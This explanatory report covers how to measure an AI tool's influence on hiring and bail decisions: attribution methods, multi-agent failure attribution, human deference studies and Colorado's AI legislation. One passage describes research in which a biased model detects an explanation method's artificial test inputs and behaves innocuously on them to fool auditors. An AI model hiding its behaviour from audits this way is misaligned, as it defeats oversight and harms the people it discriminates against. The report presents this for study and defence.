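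However, the interventional answer depends on already knowing that the manager follows the AI score. If the score and the interview rating always matched, a manager who followed the rating and ignored the score would have made the same decisions, but the method would give the AI 0 and the rating 0.5. No number of past files could distinguish these two managers, but an experiment could do so by giving the manager a few files in which the score and the rating conflict.

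### Impossibility and manipulation

Even when the model is fully available, attributions can be a poor guide to what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both "complete" and "linear", such as SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds together a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

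"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" examines methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that divide a model's output into contributions from each input. It proves that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only these attributions can't be sure of beating random guesses about how the output would respond to a change in an input. No test based on them can guarantee, for every such model, that it will detect a certain behaviour more often when it is present than when it is absent.

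To see why, suppose a tool scores candidates from a single input, their test mark. Its average score is 50, and one candidate scores 50. Completeness requires the test mark's attribution to be 0, yet one more mark on the test might raise this candidate's score by 20, lower it by 20 or leave it unchanged. The proof uses the same freedom by taking two models that behave differently near the candidate and adjusting them far from the candidate until their attributions match.

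Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on eight standard datasets, because a worst-case theorem might not matter much in practice. SHAP was close to random guessing at showing whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. LIME and other methods that use only inputs near the case could do better on simple tables of data, but not on images. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, or to something as simple as the hiring rule, where one can list all eight combinations.

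Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. If a candidate thinks the AI tool penalised parental leave, the developer can remove the employment gap from the application and run the tool again. This is a more direct but-for test of the AI score than any attribution, but it requires the developer to have kept the version of the tool that scored the candidate.

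A later paper, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), contains an impossibility result for much simpler functions with only one group of correlated inputs. It also contains a positive result for methods that give credit to groups of inputs. In the manager's case, such a method could give the score and the rating a single shared attribution of 0.5, which would be accurate but would not help a court that has to compare them.

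A developer might also try to deceive an auditor. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that both methods test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. They trained a detector to recognise the artificial cases and built it into a discriminatory model. The model based its decisions in real cases on race or sex alone, but switched to a harmless input when the detector flagged a case as artificial.

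A discriminatory model can hide its bias by detecting the artificial inputs that an explanation method feeds it and responding to them differently. Researchers tried this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German credit applicants, and reported that the explanations made the discriminatory models look innocuous. The interventional method is especially vulnerable because it mixes inputs in combinations that may never occur in real applications. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt at a defence. An auditor could also use pairs of realistic applications that differ in one respect, which should be harder for a detector to spot.

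### Influence that passes through the interviewer

The interventional method leaves out how the inputs affect one another in the outside world, a choice Janzing and colleagues made deliberately. This weakness matters more for decisions involving people than for software. If the interviewer reads the AI score before rating the candidate, some of the AI's influence comes through the rating.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with salaries. More education can lead to a more senior job and so to higher pay. A measure of education's effect should therefore let seniority change with education, but not age, because education doesn't affect age. The interventional method leaves seniority unchanged, and the conditional method changes age too. A variant called do-SHAP handles both correctly by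 using the average outcome that would result if somebody set the chosen inputs and everything that depends on them responded.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to the individual arrows in a causal diagram. Its method, DAG-SHAP, credits an input for influence that originates with it, including influence that reaches the outcome through other inputs, but not for influence it passes on from another input.

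The next table compares these methods when the interviewer always copies the AI score. The candidate has a favourable score and rating, as before. The manager follows the score in one column and the interviewer's rating in the other. The DAG-SHAP figures follow from the properties Sun and colleagues give for the method.

| Method | Manager follows the AI score | Manager follows the interview rating |
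|---|---|---|
| Conditional | AI 0.25, rating 0.25 | AI 0.25, rating 0.25 |
| Interventional | AI 0.5, rating 0 | AI 0, rating 0.5 |
| do-SHAP | AI 0.5, rating 0 | AI 0.25, rating 0.25 |
| DAG-SHAP | AI 0.5, rating 0 | AI 0.5, rating 0 |

In the right-hand column, the AI score determines every decision, because the interviewer copies it and the manager copies the interviewer. The interventional method still assigns the AI zero influence. An employer could present that zero as proof that its AI tool had no influence, when it shows only that the manager didn't look at the score.

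The disagreement between do-SHAP and DAG-SHAP is harder to settle, and more data wouldn't help, because it is about what the measure is for. One could argue that the AI deserves all the credit because the interviewer added nothing, or that the interviewer was supposed to form a separate view and shares responsibility for failing to.

Both methods require someone to supply a correct causal diagram. In the hiring example, this person would need to know whether the interviewer sees the AI score first, which is often what the employer and the candidate disagree about. Parafita and colleagues replace the many separate formulas that do-SHAP used to need with one trained model. They also extend the method to real-world processes that nobody can query like software, which could in principle include a manager's decisions. But their method assumes that every combination of values has some chance of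 occurring. If the score and the rating never conflict, the assumption fails, and do-SHAP can't recover the figures in the table from the employer's records.

### Models that belong to different companies

An AI score may come from a company that won't reveal how it works, as in the SCHUFA case. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, offer a way to trace influence through a chain of such models. Their main motivation is consumer scores, such as a credit score that a bank feeds into its own loan-approval model. The bank and the scoring company usually can't share their models because both are proprietary.

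DeepSHAP works backwards through a chain of models. The company at the end of the chain calculates attributions for its own inputs, including the score it bought. The company that produced the score then divides the score's attribution among its own inputs, in proportion to how much each contributed to the score, so neither company needs to see the other's model.

Suppose an employer uses a model to predict each candidate's chance of success in a job, and one of the model's inputs is a score from an outside company. One candidate scores 20 points lower than a comparison candidate, and the employer attributes a 10-percentage-point drop in the prediction to this difference. The outside company finds that 15 of the 20 points come from an employment gap and 5 from a test result. Each point of the score accounts for half a percentage point, so 7.5 percentage points of the drop are attributed to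 the gap and 2.5 to the test result. The companies then average such results over many comparison candidates.

People measuring influence have to agree on the comparison group, and the choice can change the answer considerably. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explain a prediction of a 74-year-old man's risk of death. His age and sex matter a lot when he is compared with the general population, but when he is compared with other older men, his sex no longer matters and his physical activity matters much more. A rejected candidate might similarly want to be compared with the people who advanced, while the employer might prefer to compare the candidate with all applicants.

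DeepSHAP also gives only an approximation, and it covers chains of software. If an interviewer stands between the outside company's score and the employer's decision, the chain has to include a model of the interviewer, with all the problems that brings. Still, DeepSHAP weakens a bank's or an employer's claim that trade secrecy makes any joint explanation impossible.

### Finding which AI agent caused a failure

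A related problem arises when several AI components produce a result together. In a multi-agent system, AI agents built on language models take turns working on a task. One might search the web, another do calculations, and a third write the answer. If the answer is wrong, the developer wants to know which agent to fix.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems, and three experts marked the agent and step responsible for each. An error is "decisive" if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a failure has several decisive errors, the earliest is treated as the cause.

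The benchmark's definition resembles the but-for test, except that Zhang and colleagues assume the agents also act correctly after the corrected step. The ordinary but-for test leaves everything else unchanged, so if two unrelated errors would each have ruined the answer, neither is a but-for cause. Zhang and colleagues would blame the earlier error, because they assume that correcting it also removes the later one.

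*DeFA* (2026) gives an example from the benchmark in which an agent correctly retrieved a ranking of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared it with a second ranking and left out one film, *Demon Slayer*, so the system reported that the lists shared five films instead of six. The paper's method traced the failure to step 16, as the experts had.

Accuracy has improved a great deal since 2025:

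| Method | Failures tested | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* | Who&When, 58 from a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, 126 from automatically built systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
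| *DeFA* | Who&When, all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| *DeFA* | Who&When Pro, sample of 300 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Finding the exact step remains difficult in long tasks. *DeFA* found it in only 17.2% of the Who&When failures that took between 33 and 130 steps.

The much better results on Who&When Pro should be interpreted cautiously. According to *ReCast* (2026), the builders of this larger benchmark inserted errors into successful runs and kept only those that turned success into failure, so they know what caused each failure without relying on expert opinion. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the inserted errors can leave traces. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple program that read each step's reasoning in isolation identified the faulty step 95–100% of the time.

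In one system, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step. Models that Xu and Gao trained on Who&When Pro's answers scored nearly 100% on that system, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points. *DeFA* used models without that training, so the finding doesn't discredit its 80.3% result. Still, a high score on Who&When Pro doesn't prove that a model is good at causal reasoning.

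There may also be no single right answer about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently reviewed 289 runs and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might accept an attempt to write code. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks made AI models look worse than they were by marking reasonable answers wrong. The same disagreement would be awkward for a court, since two honest experts could blame different components.

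Most of these methods also only estimate what a correction would have done. Liao and colleagues, for example, ask a language model whether repairing a step would have rescued the task, rather than rerunning the task. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) claims in its title that the rerun is necessary. Rerunning seems clearly better when the developer has saved the system's state, though agents can behave differently from one run to the next, so a single rerun might not be enough. Rerunning isn't possible for the people involved, because an employer, for example, can't reset an interviewer's memory and repeat the interview.

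### Which legal questions measurement can help answer

These methods are most useful for comparisons across many decisions. If a law covers any AI output that makes a real contribution, an experiment that hides the score from some managers could provide fairly direct evidence. A clear difference between their decisions and those of other managers would show that the score affects decisions. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it has no influence, especially if the experiment was small.

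A predominance threshold requires more, because someone must also measure the other factors and put them on the same scale. Suppose changing the AI score from 60 to 40 alters 15% of decisions, and changing the interview rating from 4 to 3 alters 10%. The AI has more influence only if a 20-point change in its score is comparable to a one-point change in the interview rating. A legislature that uses such a threshold should therefore specify the method, the comparison group and the size of the changes. Otherwise each side's expert can choose the ones that suit their client.

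An AI component's influence on a single past decision is harder to measure. Suppose an experiment large enough that chance hardly matters finds that managers reject 80% of candidates with unfavourable AI scores when they see the score, and 65% of similar candidates when they don't. Out of every 100 such candidates, at least 15 of the 80 rejections must be due to showing the score. At most 35 can be, since only 35 of the 100 would have advanced without it. If nothing else is known about a candidate rejected by a manager who saw the score, the probability that the score made the difference is between 19% (15/80) and 44% (35/80). If an unfavourable score never persuades a manager to advance anyone, the probability is 19%, but the experiment still can't identify which candidates were rejected because of the score.

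No measure of influence can settle who was at fault, or what a court should imagine in the AI score's place.

Better records would help more than better attribution methods in single cases. If a manager writes down a provisional decision before seeing the AI score, and later changes "advance" to "reject" without any other new information, the change is direct evidence that the score mattered for that candidate. The evidence isn't perfect, because a manager might put little thought into a provisional decision or change their mind for other reasons. But it concerns the actual candidate and doesn't depend on choosing between two versions of SHAP.

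## Whether human reviewers exercise independent judgement

The replacement and predominance tests both rely on human reviewers exercising their own judgement. A 35-point interview, for example, can offset a 40-point AI score only if the interviewer sometimes reaches a different view. If reviewers usually follow the AI, both tests will miss decisions that the AI in effect makes.

The evidence is mixed. In one large hiring experiment, people gave up their own view in most cases where they disagreed with an AI system, while judges in two US trials kept theirs in most such cases.

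### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice often ask someone for an estimate, show them the advice, and then ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that the person moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an interviewer would rate a candidate 70 out of 100, but settles on 58 after seeing an AI tool's rating of 40. The interviewer has moved 12 of the 30 points towards the AI's rating, so the weight of advice is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if the interviewer ignored the AI's rating and 1 if they adopted it.

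Whether a weight of 0.4 is too high or too low depends on how accurate the interviewer and the AI tool are and how related their mistakes are. If they are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, a weight of 0.5 would usually give the best estimate. An average weight can also mislead, because if half of the interviewers copy the AI and half ignore it, the average is 0.5 even though nobody compromised. The weight is undefined when the first estimate already matches the advice, because there is no distance to move.

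For yes-or-no decisions, the closest equivalent is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Cases of initial agreement are left out because people who already agree with the advice have no reason to change, so including them can make the AI's influence look smaller. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. If they had initially agreed with the advice in 80% of cases, that 7% of all cases would be 35% of the disagreements.

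### Screening candidates with a biased AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran an experiment that resembles the hiring example. They analysed 1,526 choices by 528 people recruited online in the US. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The résumés signalled race through names and membership of student groups. Separate volunteers had rated the qualified candidates' work histories as similar.

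Participants first chose without any AI, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or extremely biased. For high-status jobs, they favoured white candidates 49% of the time without AI. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other candidates. When moderately biased recommendations favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time.

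The 90% figure is easy to misread. Participants had to pick three people, and Wilson and colleagues dropped the choices that included the unqualified candidate, so every remaining choice had two people from one group and one from the other. The AI's bias affected which group got the extra place.

Participants also had little reason to resist the AI's recommendations, because the résumés were equally good and following the AI didn't mean choosing a weaker candidate. A recruiter who saw one clearly stronger candidate might have behaved differently. But a biased recommendation can most easily decide who gets an interview when qualified candidates are closely matched.

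Participants who thought the AI's recommendations were poor still followed them to some extent. For high-status jobs, an AI that recommended only non-white candidates lowered these participants' chance of favouring white candidates by about 45 percentage points. So if a manager sincerely says they disregard the AI score, that is only weak evidence that they do.

### When people rely too little on the system

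People can also trust an automated system too little. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students acted as quality inspectors. They saw rectangles of different heights and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be taller. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict.

Half of the students had an easy version in which the two kinds of item differed clearly, and half had a hard one. Every student worked with two systems, an accurate one that flagged 87% of defective items and 13% of intact ones, and a less accurate one that flagged 69% and 31%. Douer and Meyer then used their ResQu formula to calculate each group's human share and compared it with the share a perfectly rational person would have had.

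| Student's task | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students generally adjusted in the right direction. They relied less on the weaker system, and those with the easy task relied less on either system. But students with the hard task and the accurate system overestimated their own ability, so they contributed almost four times as much as they should have and would have done better by copying the light.

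These students learned after every item whether they had been right. Interviewers seldom find out how a rejected candidate would have performed, so learning when to trust an AI tool is harder for them.

The right amount of independence also depends on which mistakes the system's designer wanted to avoid. Douer and Meyer describe a system that distinguishes defective items from intact ones as well as the balanced system does, but almost never misses a defect. It flags 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones, so only about half of the items it flags are defective. According to their model, a person with the hard task should have a 73% share with this system, compared with 12% with the balanced one. Similarly, if an employer buys a hiring tool designed to let almost no bad hires through, its reviewers should be ready to overturn many of the tool's rejections.

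### Judges who see a risk score

The most useful field evidence comes from American courts. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula based on a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It gives judges risk scores and a recommendation on whether to release the defendant before trial or require cash bail. Researchers ran experiments in which the PSA scored every defendant but judges saw the result only in randomly chosen cases. The other cases show how often judges' decisions match the recommendation when they haven't seen it.

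In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see the PSA and in 75.5% when the judge did. The 5.6 percentage point difference has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 75.5% agreement rate overstates how often the judge followed the PSA, because at least 60% of that agreement would have happened anyway. Without seeing the PSA, the judge disagreed with it in only 30.1% of cases, so seeing it can account for at most 30.1 of the 75.5 percentage points. The independent share of the agreement may be much higher than 60%.

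An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the algorithm's recommendations had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The later analysis found that the decisions shifted slightly towards the recommendations but were no more accurate.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests from the largest recent trial, which took place in four Utah counties. The judges worked from files without a hearing, and they were harsher than the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). They required cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they didn't see it and 46.1% when they did. They released someone against its recommendation in about 5% of cases either way. Agreement therefore rose from about 42% to 48% when judges saw the PSA.

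The next table puts the hiring experiment and the two trials on the same scale. The last column gives the share of the original disagreement that disappeared when people saw the AI output.

| Setting | Agreement without seeing the output | Agreement after seeing it | Disagreement that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, high-status jobs, AI recommending only white candidates | 49% | 90% | 81% |
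| Dane County judge | 70% | 76% | 19% |
| Utah judges | 42% | 48% | 10% |

In the hiring experiment's other three extreme conditions, between 67% and 81% of the disagreement disappeared. All these figures are net changes, so a judge's moves away from the PSA in some cases would offset moves towards it in others.

The judges resisted AI advice more than the online participants did, but this may be because of differences in the tasks rather than professional experience. The judges had settled habits and cases that differed in obvious ways, while the online participants had four minutes to choose between similar résumés, with little at stake. In the hiring experiment, participants with hiring experience weren't noticeably better at resisting the advice.

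The difference has a large effect in the hiring example. Suppose that the three inputs would be independent and equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable if nobody saw the AI score. An interviewer who never sees the score would disagree with it half the time, and the employer would reject 75% of candidates with unfavourable AI scores. If the interviewer sees the score first and adopts it in 19% of the cases where they would have disagreed, the rejection rate rises to about 80%. If they adopt it in 81% of those cases, the rate rises to about 95%, which is close to the "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA judgment.

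### Agreement and deference

Suppose two interviewers each end up agreeing with the AI score for 90 out of 100 candidates. The first interviewer's initial decisions matched the score for 88 candidates, and she changed two more after seeing it. The second interviewer's matched for 50, and he changed 40. If the employer kept only the final decisions, the two interviewers would look the same.

Several designs can separate deference from independent agreement:

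| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the AI output in randomly chosen cases | How much seeing the output changes decisions on average | Doesn't show which decisions changed |
| Record a judgement before showing the output | Whether this reviewer changed their mind about this case | Writing down a view may make people stick to it |
| Include invented cases with outputs known to be wrong | Whether reviewers catch errors | Reviewers may recognise the test cases |
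| Show everyone the same prediction, but only some people a recommendation | Whether people respond to being told what to do as well as to the information | Works only if the tool can separate the two |

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output also tends to make people rely less on the AI, so the test changes the behaviour it measures. If an employer tests its interviewers this way for a month and then goes back to showing them the AI score first, the test will understate how much they normally defer to the score.

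A single early experiment can also mislead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 2018 research by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. Reviewers might also come to trust a tool more over time if it seldom makes obvious mistakes. The methods paper *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (July 2026) covers how to design experiments for people who see such advice repeatedly.

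For hiring, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see an AI prediction, and people who see a prediction with reasons. It also suggests checking whether reviewers defer more for some groups of applicants than for others. If interviewers question low scores for men but accept them for women, the employer could have a serious problem even if the overall rate of deference is modest.

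### Following advice because it is safer

Judges in Kentucky received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others, which provided a natural test of whether people respond to a recommendation itself. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions behind them stayed the same.

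Albright suggests that the recommendations exposed judges to less blame for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can cite it, while one who ignored it has to defend the decision alone. Similarly, a hiring manager may find it easy to justify rejecting a candidate with a low AI score, but embarrassing to have hired one who turns out badly. The manager could defer for this reason without believing that the AI is right, and training on the tool's weaknesses would then do little to prevent it.

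Written reasons can overstate an AI's influence as well as understate it, because a judge can mention a risk score without having relied on it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in criminal courts selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions in pretrial hearings. Similarly, if an employer says it rejected a candidate because of a low AI score, the manager may have decided first and cited the score afterwards to justify the decision.

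### Overrides that make decisions worse

Frequent overrides are in one sense good evidence of independent judgement, but they may not improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in one US city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The data ran from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

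*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that the other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Some human discretion was therefore valuable, but a rule that gave every judge the same freedom would mostly have protected bad overrides.

*Man and machine* suggests how good overrides might differ from bad ones. It describes a model that predicted judges' decisions. Giving the model extra information improved its predictions for judges who outperformed the algorithm but worsened them for the others. One explanation is that the better judges used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, while the others reacted to irrelevant information. The review also mentions evidence that departures from recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, which may reflect bias.

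In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the PSA automatically would have led to more mistakes than leaving decisions to the judge, mostly because the PSA recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. These studies measure how well decisions match a defendant's later behaviour, but a judge may also care about other things, such as whether someone will lose their job while in jail. Still, it seems clear that whether overrides help or hurt can depend on the tool.

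The override rate alone is a poor measure of independent judgement, which is a problem for laws that exempt decisions with meaningful human involvement. A manager who reverses one in ten AI recommendations at random adds errors without exercising judgement. Judged by override rate, that manager would look more independent than a careful one who overrides an excellent tool once a year.

### Caseworkers in Poland

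In 2014, Polish job centres began using an automated system to sort unemployed people. A staff member interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored the answers and assigned the person one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for, and people in the third profile could apply for very little. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind the system in 2018, and the government dropped the system in 2019.

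In an official evaluation, 44% of staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Yet many staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker. Using interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that staff who criticised the algorithm were still reluctant to override it, partly because of policy and the way job centres were run.

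Staff also worked around the system without openly correcting it. GISWatch reports that some adjusted a person's profile to match what that person wanted. Because staff entered the interview answers, a caseworker could in principle change an answer to get a different profile without recording an override. A low override rate could therefore result from unrecorded human judgement as well as from deference. A court would find this hard to detect from the system's records, which would show only the answers and the resulting profile.

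Much of the earlier research attributed deference to the limits of human attention and reasoning. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on Polish staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. On this view, two equally capable caseworkers might oversee the same system very differently because one has a supportive manager or a smaller caseload.

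### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green thinks that evidence of this kind undermines the practice of regulating government algorithms by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make the problem worse, because they make a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt but don't correct its faults.

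Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

The hiring experiment supports Green's first claim quite strongly, at least for quick choices between similar candidates. The court trials support it less directly. The judges didn't defer much, but seeing the PSA didn't make the Dane County judge more accurate. Green's second claim, that oversight rules legitimise bad tools, is about what agencies and vendors do, so experiments on individual reviewers can't establish it. An agency might have bought the same tool even without an oversight rule.

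### Whether training, time and authority help

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many policies have never given reviewers a fair chance to exercise independent judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that reviewers must know they may override the system, be able to do so without hurting their careers, see relevant information when they decide, and receive training that includes cases in which the system was wrong. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* similarly treats human review as weak evidence of a safeguard unless reviewers have time, authority and information.

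There is some evidence that such conditions matter. The students in Douer and Meyer's experiment relied less on both systems when they could see the items more clearly. This suggests that an interviewer who sees the full application may think more independently than one who sees only a summary and an AI score.

The evidence on training is weaker. Some participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before they saw any résumés. Taking the test first was associated with a shift of about 13% towards candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. A study cited in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* reports that warning people about AI errors reduces how much of an AI's bias they pick up.

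*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) offers the most encouraging evidence from real recruiters. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters could look at a list of candidates suggested by an AI system, or skip it and search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. The database hid each candidate's name, photograph and gender.

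The recruiters' own lists were more balanced between women and men than the AI's. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates. Results were also fairer when recruiters deliberated more. The recruiters could add people the AI had missed, rather than only approve or reject its recommendations.

However, the recruiters chose when to use the AI, partly based on how difficult a vacancy seemed and which industry it was in, so the vacancies in each group may have differed from the start. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The study measured gender balance among suitable candidates, which doesn't show how far recruiters deferred to the AI or whether employers hired the people they contacted.

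More capable AI could make it harder for reviewers to stay careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI. With a higher-quality one, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, apparently because they stopped making an effort. If this is common, an employer can't assume that pairing a better tool with a more experienced reviewer will produce better decisions.

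No single one of these findings should carry much weight. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either conceptual argument or controlled studies with fairly artificial checking tasks. A more direct test would randomly give some working interviewers twice as long per candidate, or promise them that overrides won't affect their performance ratings, and then compare how many planted errors they and the other interviewers catch.

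Green's proposal and the case for better oversight are compatible on this point. An employer that wants credit for human review could be required to show that its reviewers catch a reasonable share of known errors under their normal workload. That would be much more informative than a written policy that reviewers may disagree, and would also show whether their overrides do any good.

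## Who must prove that the AI influenced the decision

If nobody kept good evidence of how a manager used an AI score, the outcome of a dispute about the score's influence depends on who has the burden of proof. In most US civil cases, the claimant must show that a fact is more likely true than not. A rejected candidate can rarely do this, because the employer holds the score, the interview notes and the manager's emails. A law can help by creating a presumption, which requires a court or regulator to treat a fact as true until the other side disproves it.

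Presumptions matter less when there is good evidence. In the earlier invented experiment, the AI score made the difference for between 19% and 44% of the low-scoring candidates whom managers rejected after seeing it. Because both figures are below 50%, the employer would win whether the candidate had to prove that the score probably made the difference or the employer had to prove that it probably didn't. The burden of proof would decide the case only if nobody had run the experiment.

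### Colorado's two acts

On 17 May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to enact comprehensive AI legislation, according to Boudjalis, in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. The act's duties applied to AI systems that made important decisions about people or were a "substantial factor" in them. The act defined that phrase broadly. An AI output qualified if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the result, even if it didn't. The 40-point score in the hiring example would have qualified for every candidate.

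The act was due to start on 30 June 2026, but the legislature replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) explains that the new act drops the duty of reasonable care, compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and focuses on telling people how AI affected them.

The new act applies when an AI output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a de minimis factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people or by "otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

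The Colorado General Assembly also excluded calculators, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. The act doesn't cover routine scheduling, advertising, or fraud prevention either.

Lawyers and lobbyists have described the new threshold differently, but they could all be right because they compare it with different laws. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, a law firm's article written before the act passed, called it a higher bar than the 2024 act's, which an AI system could meet just by assisting with a decision it was capable of altering. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that it was "significantly lower" than California's replacement test.

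How much higher this threshold is than the 2024 one depends on what "affects the outcome" means. If it means the result would have been different without the AI's unfavourable score, the act doesn't cover the candidate with 0 points. But the act gives scoring as an example of how an output can affect an outcome. If scoring a candidate is enough, the act covers this candidate, and the change from 2024 is fairly small.

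### The two draft standards

The act allows the state attorney general to write rules about material influence, including presumptions. The Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, put the same presumption in both of its August 2026 drafts. It covers outputs such as scores, rankings and recommendations, as well as outputs that limit the options or set a threshold. The department would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it met three conditions:

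- The output was about the person whom the decision concerned.
- The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or the organisation used it to screen the information that the decision-maker saw.
- The decision was consistent with it.

The organisation could then rebut the presumption. The drafts differ mainly in how they define a de minimis factor and what evidence would show that the output was one.

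| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What a de minimis factor is | One with only a trifling, trivial or incidental effect on the outcome | One that isn't a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | This alone doesn't make the AI output de minimis | The output may be de minimis if independent factors mattered significantly more |
| What can rebut the presumption | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off; or other persuasive evidence shows independent judgement | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that was consistent with the result, and had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis |

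The employment law firm Fisher Phillips warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that Standard 1 would probably cover an AI recommendation that "just nudges" a decision, even if a person gave several other things more weight. Standard 2 brings back the phrase "substantial factor", but with a much narrower meaning than it had in 2024. This meaning also differs from that of tort law's "substantial factor" test, which courts developed to decide who caused a harm.

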